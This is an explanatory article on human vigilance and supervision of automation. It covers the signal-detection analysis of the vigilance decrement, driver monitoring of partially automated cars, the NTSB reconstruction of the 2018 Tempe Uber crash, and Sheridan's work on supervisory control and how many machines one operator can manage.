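Later experiments confirmed the general pattern. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can appear within a few minutes. People also respond more slowly to the signals they do detect. In 1958 Jenkins had observers watch a version of Mackworth's clock while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. They missed more signals and reacted more slowly as time passed, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

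### Sensitivity and caution

An observer can miss a signal because it looks no different from everything else, or because they notice something but are not sure enough to report it. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

Suppose a driver has to judge whether cars waiting at junctions are sticking out into the lane. The evidence from each glance is stronger on average for a protruding car, but it varies enough that some safely stopped cars look more dangerous than some protruding ones. The driver reports a hazard whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Reporting a real hazard is a hit, and reporting a harmless car is a false alarm.

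Let H be the share of hazards that the driver reports and F the share of harmless cars that the driver reports by mistake. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from hazards and the average evidence from harmless cars. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those two averages. It is positive for a cautious observer, who reports a hazard only on strong evidence. The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for hazards and harmless cars.

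In the following example, hits fall from 90 to 75 percent during a watch, and false alarms fall from 10 to 5 percent.

| | Start of watch | End of watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 75% |
| False alarms | 10% | 5% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −1.64 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| Criterion, c | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Sensitivity fell and caution rose. Combining the two formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, which separates their effects on hits. Of the 0.61 drop in z(H), lower sensitivity accounts for 0.12 and greater caution for 0.49, or about 80 percent. The extra caution alone would have reduced hits to 79 percent.

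How much of the drop in detection comes from lower sensitivity and how much from greater caution depends on the false alarm rate. If that rate had stayed at 10 percent, the two would have contributed equally, but if it had fallen to 3 percent, caution would explain practically the whole drop. An experiment's detection rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

Growing caution can be a reasonable response to rare signals. If a share p of the events are signals, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the criterion that minimises errors is:

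c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

To be right as often as possible when half of the events are signals, an observer with a d′ of 2.56 should set the criterion, c, at 0, and will detect 90 percent of the signals. When only 1 percent of events are signals, the best criterion for that goal rises to 1.79, and the observer will detect just 30 percent. A driver should use a lower criterion than this, because missing a hazard can do far more harm than braking needlessly. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion would return to 0 even with so few signals.

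People miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare, and rarity can have this effect even without a long watch. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, observers watched short dashcam clips and reported whether they saw a hazardous event. Their miss rate was more than twice as high when 4 percent of the clips contained one as when half did. The miss rate rose further as the researchers reduced the share of clips with hazards to 1 percent.

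Observers may learn during a long watch how rare the signals are. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that participants tended to start by reporting more signals than there were, then reduced their reports towards the true number. On this account, part of the vigilance decrement occurs because observers start out expecting too many signals and then correct that expectation.

### What changes during the watch

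The dispute over sensitivity and caution began almost as soon as researchers applied signal detection theory to vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, describes two experiments from 1963 with conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive.

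Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that detection could decline because people became more cautious about reporting signals or because they became less sensitive to them, depending on the task. He had listeners monitor sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. In one task, each sound was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone within it, so listeners could judge each sound on its own. In the other, each sound was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so they had to remember the normal loudness. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate as listeners became more cautious. Sensitivity, measured by d′, fell only in the most demanding combination, when the sounds came quickly and listeners had to compare them with memory.

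A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority of 138 conditions from 42 studies. The decline depended on memory load, event rate, and whether people were judging physical features, such as brightness, or symbols, such as digits.

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this apparent loss could be an artefact. Observers in modern vigilance tasks make very few false alarms. Greater caution should reduce both hits and false alarms, but a false-alarm rate near zero can barely fall. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that greater caution then becomes indistinguishable from lower sensitivity.

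An example shows how large the error can be. An observer starts with 90 percent hits and 1 percent false alarms, which gives a d′ of 3.61. The observer then becomes more cautious without losing sensitivity, so hits fall to 75 percent and the true false-alarm rate falls to 0.17 percent. If the second period contains 100 harmless events, the observer will most likely make no false alarms. Because z(0) is infinite, researchers commonly replace zero with half an event, which here gives a rate of 0.5 percent. The calculated d′ is then 3.25, so sensitivity appears to have fallen by 0.36 when it has not changed.

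To avoid this problem, Thomson and colleagues asked people to report words for four-legged animals. For one group they mixed in words for animals without four legs, which were easy to report by mistake. They then compared responses to only these two kinds of word, and found that people had become more cautious but were just as good at telling the two apart.

Fraulini and colleagues published a rebuttal in 2017 arguing that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature, and the Dalhousie review agrees. The artefact is real, but it can't explain results from older tasks with many false alarms, such as the loss of sensitivity that Jane Mackworth and Taylor found.

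McCarley and Yamani added a third possibility in 2021, that observers sometimes stop attending altogether. They varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported it, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and greater caution shifts it towards stronger signals. Lapses of attention lower its top, because a person who isn't attending will miss even an obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes.

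Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021) repeated the test online with 129 people in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*. Participants judged whether the gap between two markers exceeded a set size. The evidence for changes between the first and last four minutes was less even than in the earlier test: decisive for more lapses, strong for greater caution and only weak for lower sensitivity. Being at home with other things to look at may have encouraged lapses.

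In May 2026, Skinner, Cook and colleagues reported a different balance between changes in criterion and sensitivity in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. They showed people a stream of images, 10 percent of which stayed on screen for 2.04 seconds instead of 1.64. People had to label every image short or long, so a lapse appeared as a missing answer rather than a missed signal. Over blocks of about five minutes, the criterion rose by 0.068 per unit of time, and d′ fell by 0.022, which was not statistically significant. Missing answers became more common but did not cause the change in criterion.

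This does not rule out a loss of sensitivity, because the standard error is consistent with a fall in d′ of up to about 0.06 per unit of time. Even with a fall that large, caution would have contributed more than twice as much to the missed signals as the loss of sensitivity, since any change in d′ changes z(H) by only half as much. Five minutes of constant responding is also different from an hour of watching in which almost nothing needs a response.

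Growing caution is the most consistent finding across these experiments. Lapses are probably common too, and older studies may have misclassified some of them as lower sensitivity. A real loss of sensitivity seems to depend more on the task.

### Forty minutes in an automated car

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested whether drivers show the same decline. Their 22 young participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. They had to watch for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions, which the automation could not detect, and press a button when they saw one. By the end of the drive they detected 30 percent fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a press release on the study. They also reacted more slowly and found the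 monitoring difficult and stressful.

The same researchers ran a larger version in 2019 with 60 licensed drivers, whose average age was under 20. The car travelled at 60 mph along a straight, foggy road and passed a stopped vehicle every 2 or 4 seconds. Each vehicle was visible for a third of a second. About one in 19 was a hazard because it stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, so drivers met between 0.8 and 1.6 hazards a minute.

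Rice University reported that detection fell by 7 to 21 percent over the 40 minutes, depending on the condition. Most of the decline occurred between the first and second ten-minute periods, with no clear fall after that. Even in the first ten minutes, the best group detected only about 88 percent of the hazards. Drivers did worse when vehicles came more often or appeared unpredictably on either side of the road.

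False alarms also fell, so some of the decline in detection came from drivers becoming more reluctant to report hazards. The practice drive may have contributed, because one vehicle in ten was dangerous there, almost twice the rate in the main drive. Drivers may have started the main drive expecting too many hazards and then adjusted.

Greenlee and colleagues also calculated a loss of sensitivity, which they argued the practice drive could not explain. However, they measured sensitivity with A′, an alternative to d′. Simulations by McCarley and colleagues, described in *The vigilance decrement*, show that A′ can fall when caution increases and true sensitivity stays the same. The 2019 experiment is therefore good evidence that drivers detect fewer hazards over time, but weaker evidence that they become less able to recognise them.

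The size of the decline doesn't transfer directly to real roads. Drivers in the experiment met a hazard about once a minute, while the owner of a reliable Level 2 car may go weeks without having to correct it. The dashcam experiment suggests that drivers would miss more hazards when hazards are rarer. But a real obstacle usually stays in view for longer than a third of a second and grows as the car approaches. Real drivers are also in danger, which should make them more willing to respond. The experimenters took away participants' phones, so the results describe people who were at least trying to watch, without the distraction or misplaced trust that can make monitoring worse.

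There was no comparison with manual driving either, so some of the decline might have occurred in an ordinary car. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* makes that comparison in people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. They felt sleepier when supervising the car than when driving it, reacted more slowly, had more lapses of attention and fell asleep involuntarily more often. This suggests that supervision adds to the ordinary fatigue of a long drive.

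Evidence from real roads is harder to collect because researchers can't stage dangerous failures in traffic. They can instead give drivers a harmless detection task while the car is moving. For *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used such a task in four partially automated cars. They noted that nobody had yet shown the method to be accurate in those conditions.

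### Exhausted or bored

The two main explanations for why caution or attention changes during a watch are almost opposites. Resource theory holds that watching is hard work and uses up mental capacity faster than it can recover, while the underload account holds that watching demands so little that the mind drifts to other things.

Greenlee and colleagues favoured resource theory because drivers performed worse when the monitoring was harder and rated the task as demanding. But a harder task can reduce detection from the first minute without exhausting anyone. Resource theory also predicts a steeper decline in the harder conditions. The average decline was steeper in those conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

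Experiments on breaks test the theory more directly. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had 266 students watch ovals flash on a screen and report those slightly further from the centre. After about two minutes, one group rested for 1.8 minutes, another spent that time spotting letters, and the remaining students continued watching the ovals. The first two groups then returned to the ovals.

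| During the interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.016 | +18 ms |
| Letter task | −0.024 | +33 ms |
| Same task | −0.025 | +70 ms |

Resource theory predicts that people who switched to the letter task should perform better than those who carried on but worse than those who rested, because the letter task uses some of the same mental capacity as the watch. Response times fit this prediction, but sensitivity fell as much in those who switched tasks as in those who carried on. The sensitivity result is also hard to reconcile with a simple boredom account, since a change of task should have relieved the monotony at least as well as watching a countdown to the end of a rest.

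The results of experiments with more complicated displays also conflict. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Jerison found that watching three displays at once made the decline much worse. Adams and colleagues had observers monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed many signals throughout.

McWilliams and Ward (*Underload on the Road*, 2021) apply the underload account to partial automation, because a driver on a monotonous motorway has very little to do. Underload seems to describe ordinary Level 2 driving better than the Texas simulator, where drivers had to inspect a vehicle every few seconds. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025) draw a similar contrast between a long, straight road with little traffic and a city at rush hour. The same driver could be underloaded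 on one part of a journey and overloaded on another, so neither underload nor overload has to explain every case.

### What might help

Both theories imply that breaks should help, and the experiments support this, but somebody has to keep watching. In a control room, a colleague can take over the screen, but a driver alone in a car has nobody to rotate with. The closest substitute is to switch off the automation and drive manually for a while. This should help if the problem is boredom, but it may help little if the problem is exhaustion, since driving also demands attention to the road. Helton and Russell's letter task suggests that changing tasks does not have the same effect as resting.

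The theories lead to opposite advice about whether to give the observer more or less to do. Under resource theory, a designer should reduce the number of things to check and make the signals easier to see. Louder, brighter or longer signals improve detection, but extending them beyond about four seconds adds little. Greenlee and colleagues also suggest allowing automation only where monitoring demands are manageable. Under the underload account, a designer should add activity related to the task, but according to resource theory this would make an overloaded driver perform worse.

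Inserted test signals make most sense if caution is the main problem, because they stop the observer from learning that signals almost never occur. In the earlier example, raising the share of signals from 1 to 10 percent lowers the best criterion from 1.79 to 0.86. Hits rise from 30 to 66 percent, but false alarms also rise, from 0.1 to 1.6 percent. That may be worthwhile in a control room where checking an alarm takes little effort. In a car, a false alarm could make the driver brake needlessly in front of a lorry, and so could a convincing fake hazard. Training with frequent hazards is safer, and its benefits can last into later watches with fewer signals. In Greenlee's simulator, however, detection still fell after such training.

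None of these measures deals well with lapses in attention. A driver who has stopped attending will miss a test signal as easily as a real one, although the car can at least detect the miss and treat it as a sign that something is wrong. The car can also track the driver's eyes and issue a warning when they leave the road, but a person can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. A second observer helps if the two lapse independently. If each is inattentive 10 percent of the time, both will be inattentive at the same time only 1 percent of the time. Two people on the same dull watch are unlikely to lapse fully independently, so the real benefit would be smaller.

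## Failures that no alert announces

When a takeover request sounds, the driver learns at once that something is wrong and that they must deal with it. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the hazard, doubt that the car will handle it and decide to step in. Drivers get worse at noticing hazards during long periods of monitoring, but even a driver who is watching the road can fail at the other two steps.

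Having plenty of time does not prevent this. NHTSA investigated crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit emergency vehicles. In the crashes with video, the drivers should have been able to see those vehicles an average of 8 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2022). Most drivers in experiments with an alert took over in less than half that time. The 8-second average covers only crashes, so it doesn't show how many other drivers reacted in time.

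### Looking at the hazard and hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), Volvo employees supervised a car that drove itself almost flawlessly around a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about 3 seconds before the test car would reach the object. The test car braked by itself for 30 of the 106 participants. For the other 76 it neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of them (28 percent) hit the object. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 19 and 39 percent.

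The drivers who crashed were looking at the object. They had also received reminders whenever they looked away for too long, and had read or been told what the car could not do. Five of the 16 drivers who had read a manual crashed, as did 16 of the 60 who had attended a half-hour class explaining that the car would not detect objects on the road. Making drivers keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Nine of 30 crashed with this rule and 7 of 30 without it.

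Without an alert, 8 of the 30 drivers who encountered an inflatable car hit it. In the later Swedish experiment, which used takeover requests and a very similar obstacle, no driver hit the obstacle. The two experiments gave drivers different instructions, so the alert may not explain the whole difference.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* to find where the delay arose. They compared drivers who said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the object with those who said they had not. The times are medians, counted back from the object.

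| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 s before | 7.6 s before |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 2.4 s before | 1.2 s before |
| Start of steering | 1.9 s before | 1.1 s before |
| Drivers who crashed | 0 | 21 |

Both groups noticed something odd at about the same time, because the object had been briefly visible from a crest in the road. The trusting drivers then waited longer to act, and about half of those who crashed never steered. One driver said they had been about to steer around the bag but thought the car would do it.

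In the evidence-accumulation model, counting from 3 seconds away, the low-trust drivers had gathered evidence of ln(3 / 1.9) = 0.46 when they began to steer. The high-trust drivers had gathered ln(3 / 1.1) = 1.00, more than twice as much. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake accept more looming before intervening, because they would also see the obstacle approaching just before the car reacted.

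Trust is a less certain cause than the table suggests. Drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a car has a reason to say they trusted the automation. Trust can't be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. The participants knew they were in a test, the objects in front of them were no harder than a balloon or a bag, and some may have let the car continue out of curiosity.

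There was no manual driving group. However, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers in a simulator began their first manoeuvre later, and with a shorter time to collision, when supervising the automation than when driving manually. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard fully developed.

A driver who sets off wrongly believing that the car brakes for everything could make this error in the first minute. Victor and colleagues did not test that, but they staged an earlier failure for the 16 drivers with the manual. After 15 minutes, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 let it. This visible mistake did not keep the group on guard for long, since 5 of the 16 hit the bag 15 minutes later.

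### Complacency

Drivers expect a reliable car to act because it always has. Psychologists use the term "complacency" for the poor monitoring that results. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Their participants monitored an automated system. When they also had other tasks, those whose automation had been constantly reliable detected far fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation had varied in reliability. Participants detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability had varied.

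Those participants had several failures to find, but a driver may meet only one. Molloy and Parasuraman tested this case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last ten. This happened both with a simple monitoring task and with a complex one combined with other work. People who did the complex monitoring alone caught the failure equally well early and late.

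One possible reason for these results is that people were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, noted that earlier studies had always put the automated task at the edge of the display, away from the manual ones. On this reading, complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention when they have several things to do. That fits a driver who picks up a phone because the car seems to be driving well, but it fits the Swedish drivers less well, since they had no other task and were watching the object they hit.

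### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with an experimental system that did all the driving on a fixed route. Its human operator had to watch the road and intervene in emergencies, the same monitoring job a Level 2 driver has. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and an interior camera, and the times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

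| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Driving at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 s | Leaves a curve, 74 m away; the system predicts that she will move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
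| 2.6 s | Classification changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and begins a 1-second wait, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Waiting | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Wait ends; alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Travelling at 63 km/h | Begins to steer |

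She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had data on the pedestrian for more than five seconds but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second wait, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system could check the hazard and the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the second began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even a fast driver to look up.

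Besides the wait, Uber limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, under those limits, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 50 km/h even without the wait. At full braking, it needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22 metres left when it detected the emergency.

Volvo's emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three.

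According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The lower figure seems cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, although a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. Based on distance, the operator could have started braking hard as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact, more than 2.5 seconds after the car left the curve.

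The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calls this distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That is plausible, because she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, but she had put the phone in place before setting off. The NTSB also blamed Uber for no longer putting a second operator in the car and for rarely reviewing the interior camera's videos.

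### What driver monitoring achieves

A camera that tracks the driver's gaze can respond while the driver is still looking away. In the Swedish experiments, drivers without reminders looked ahead 76 percent of the time in the period 10 to 15 seconds before the object, compared with 93 percent for drivers with reminders. Of the 30 drivers without reminders, 11 looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. None of the 16 drivers in the next experiment, which added reminders, looked away for that long. A person in the back seat watched the driver on video and triggered these reminders by hand, so an automatic gaze tracker could do worse.

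A reminder can also come too late. The strictest reminder in these experiments sounded after a single glance of 3.4 seconds. In Tempe, it would have sounded about 2.6 seconds before impact. If the operator had taken 0.8 seconds to look up, she would have had 0.7 seconds left to see the pedestrian and brake in time to stop. The reminder would have helped mainly by sounding earlier, because she had already looked down for 3 seconds or more seven times in the last three minutes.

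Steering-wheel sensors are a weaker check. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Fortune that it is very easy to have a hand on the wheel while being completely disengaged from driving.

Drivers also change with experience in ways that a half-hour experiment cannot capture. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an older field study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start.

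Some owners deliberately defeat the camera. In September 2026 US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transportation secretary what regulators were doing about Tesla drivers who sleep at the wheel. His letter cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot.

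Tesla's cars track the driver's eyes, head movements and steering. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that owners get around this with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system), which directs people already struggling to supervise towards more automation. Tesla maintains that its systems "require active driver supervision" (Electrek, *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*).

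The videos show that people can sleep in these cars without the monitoring stopping them immediately, but not how common this is, because nobody knows how many drives the videos were drawn from and some may be staged.

### Whether supervised cars still crash less

Supervised automation could reduce crashes even if drivers often miss its failures. Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle every 1,000 km, and its driver misses 10 percent of these failures. That leaves one unhandled failure every 10,000 km. If a better version fails only every 10,000 km but its complacent driver misses 30 percent of the failures, one goes unhandled about every 33,000 km. Even a driver who missed every failure of the better version would be no worse off than before, if the failures were equally dangerous.

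This argument compares two versions of the automation, but the comparison that matters for road safety is with manual driving, and the data for that are poor. Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that drew on a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading and criticised gaps in the federal data.

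Road type alone can distort such a comparison. Victor and colleagues cite Swedish figures of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39 million km on all roads, and one per 126 million km on motorways. A system used only on motorways would therefore look about three times as safe as the average car even if it had no effect on safety. Drivers may also switch the system off in bad weather or heavy traffic, so the hardest kilometres are counted as manual driving.

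Test driving can't settle the question quickly either. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026 after 1.6 million km of driving in Europe, and that five other EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate. At the Swedish rate for all roads, human drivers would have had about 0.04 severe crashes over that distance. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system is no worse than human drivers would take about 117 million km without a severe crash. The regulator also checked more than 400 requirements, but its assessment is confidential. Dutch owners must pass a tutorial and a quiz before using FSD, but in Sweden more than a quarter of drivers still hit the object after a half-hour class.

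NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software detects poor visibility and warns the driver, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026). If the software doesn't, the driver gets no alert when the system reaches a limit that should trigger one. Newsday reports that the agency is reviewing nine crashes and that Tesla says its newer software would have prevented three of them.

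*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) used federal filings to report further deaths. A record that the system was engaged does not show whether it failed, whether the driver was watching or whether anyone could have avoided the crash. Redactions in the public files make those questions harder to answer.

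## Sheridan's supervisory control and one operator for many machines

A Level 2 driver supervises one machine from inside it. Each remote worker at a robotaxi company helps dozens of cars, so a car that needs a human decision may have to wait until someone is free. Thomas Sheridan's research is relevant to both arrangements, and it began with a delay that even an attentive operator could not avoid.

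### Moving and waiting

In the early 1960s, engineers were working out how to operate robot arms on the Moon from Earth. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so the operator would see the result of a movement about 2.6 seconds after making it. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how a delay slows a simple task with a remote arm. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, went on to more complex tasks. Without being instructed to, most operators made a movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then moved again.

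This "move-and-wait" strategy made the delay's effect predictable from tests without any delay. In simplified form:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay

Suppose a task takes 20 seconds without a delay, and the operator stops 8 times to check the result. With a delay of 2.6 seconds, the task takes about 41 seconds, and half of that is waiting. An operator who could combine movements and stop only 4 times would finish in about 30 seconds. Delay adds the most time in the parts of a task that need precision, because the operator can move only a little before checking again.

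Some events are too fast for this strategy. If the arm starts to drop an object, the object will have fallen before the operator sees it slip. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer at the far end that could make limited decisions by itself. The operator would send the computer a goal instead of each movement, and so would wait only once per goal.

The same arithmetic applies to any machine that stops for human input. Its total waiting time is the number of stops multiplied by the average wait, so halving the number of stops saves as much time as halving the average wait.

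### What a supervisor does

In *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. A robot arm at his MIT laboratory in the late 1970s illustrates them. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator first plans the steps, then teaches them to the arm by guiding it with a control handle and pressing buttons to record each one. The arm grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls. If the pull meets resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm lets go and repeats the turn.

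While the arm works, the operator monitors it and can intervene by pulling on the handle. Afterwards the operator can learn from the result and save an improved program for the next nut. Even this arm had a takeover problem, because the arm moved under computer control but the handle did not, so their positions no longer matched when the operator took over. The system had to remove the mismatch before manual control could continue.

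Planning and learning usually happen while the machine isn't running. Response time matters mainly for monitoring and intervening, which make up nearly all of a Level 2 driver's job.

### Ten ways to share a decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels at which a computer can take part in a decision. Later authors have reworded the list several times, but in outline it runs:

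| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
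| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

These levels are unrelated to the SAE levels for cars. SAE's Level 5 is full automation, while a machine at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 can't act without permission.

At levels 5 and 6, the human's response time affects what the machine does. Suppose a computer recommends closing a valve, and the operator needs 40 seconds to check whether this is safe. At level 5, the valve closes after 40 seconds if the operator agrees, and stays open if the operator objects or has left the room. At level 6 with a 30-second limit, the valve closes after 30 seconds, even if the operator would have objected 10 seconds later. A veto therefore protects against a bad decision only if the time limit is longer than the human needs. Inagaki and Sheridan's criticism of Level 3 cars also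 depended on what a machine does when nobody answers.

One machine can work at several levels of automation at once. A robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian on its own, but it may wait for human approval at a broken traffic light. Giving a level for each decision is therefore more informative than giving one for the whole car.

### How often to look

When nothing prompts the supervisor, they have to decide for themselves when to look. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, worked out the best interval between looks. After each look, the supervisor adjusts the controls as well as the new information allows. The information then goes out of date, and the settings fit the process less and less well. But each look also has a cost, such as the time it takes from other work. If the supervisor looks every T minutes, then:

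average net value = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ V(t) dt − C/T

V(t) is the expected value per minute of running the process on information that is t minutes old, and C is the value lost by taking one look. The best interval between looks, T, gives the highest net value. The supervisor must choose T before knowing what the next look will reveal, so V(t) is an average over everything it might reveal.

For example, suppose an operator sets the flow of water into a tank while demand drifts at random. Outdated settings waste 4 cents a minute for every minute since the last look, and each look costs 50 cents of the operator's time. If the operator looks every T minutes, the information is on average T/2 minutes old, so the waste averages 2T cents a minute, and looking costs 50/T cents a minute. The total is lowest when T = √(50/2) = 5 minutes.

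| Minutes between looks | Waste (cents per minute) | Cost of looking (cents per minute) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |

Looking twice as often as is ideal, or half as often, raises the total loss by only a quarter, so the interval doesn't need to be exact. If the waste grew four times as fast, the best interval would fall to 2.5 minutes.

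Looking away is more dangerous in driving because the harm is sudden rather than gradual. An outdated view of the road does no harm until there is a hazard, when it can be fatal. If a hazard becomes visible 5 seconds before the last moment for braking, and the driver needs 2 seconds to respond, looking away for more than 3 seconds may be too long. The operator in the Tempe crash looked away for far longer than 3 seconds.

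People don't follow the ideal strategy closely even in simple tasks. In the experiment in *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants predicted a randomly varying signal and were penalized for each sample and for their errors. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when long intervals were best, which is the opposite of the Tempe operator's mistake. One likely reason is that the signal was always changing, so participants learned something new from each sample, whereas a driver who checks on a reliable car almost always finds nothing wrong. The model is more useful for working out how often a supervisor should look than for predicting how often a bored supervisor will look.

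### From one machine to several

A supervisor who needs to attend to a machine only now and then can look after others in between. Robotics researchers estimate how many from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the human needs to deal with it. The number of machines that one person can manage is called the fan-out:

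fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 6. While the first machine works alone, the operator has just enough time to deal with the other five.

This assumes that the machines need help in turn and that the operator switches between them instantly. Real machines sometimes need help at the same moment. The operator may also be slow to notice that one has stopped, or may have to work out what it was doing. Mary Cummings and co-authors therefore added the time that machines spend waiting:

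fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each machine in the example waits 3 minutes on average, the fan-out drops from 6 to 3. The waiting time depends on how many machines there are, so it has to come from measurements or a model of the queue.

### How a queue builds up

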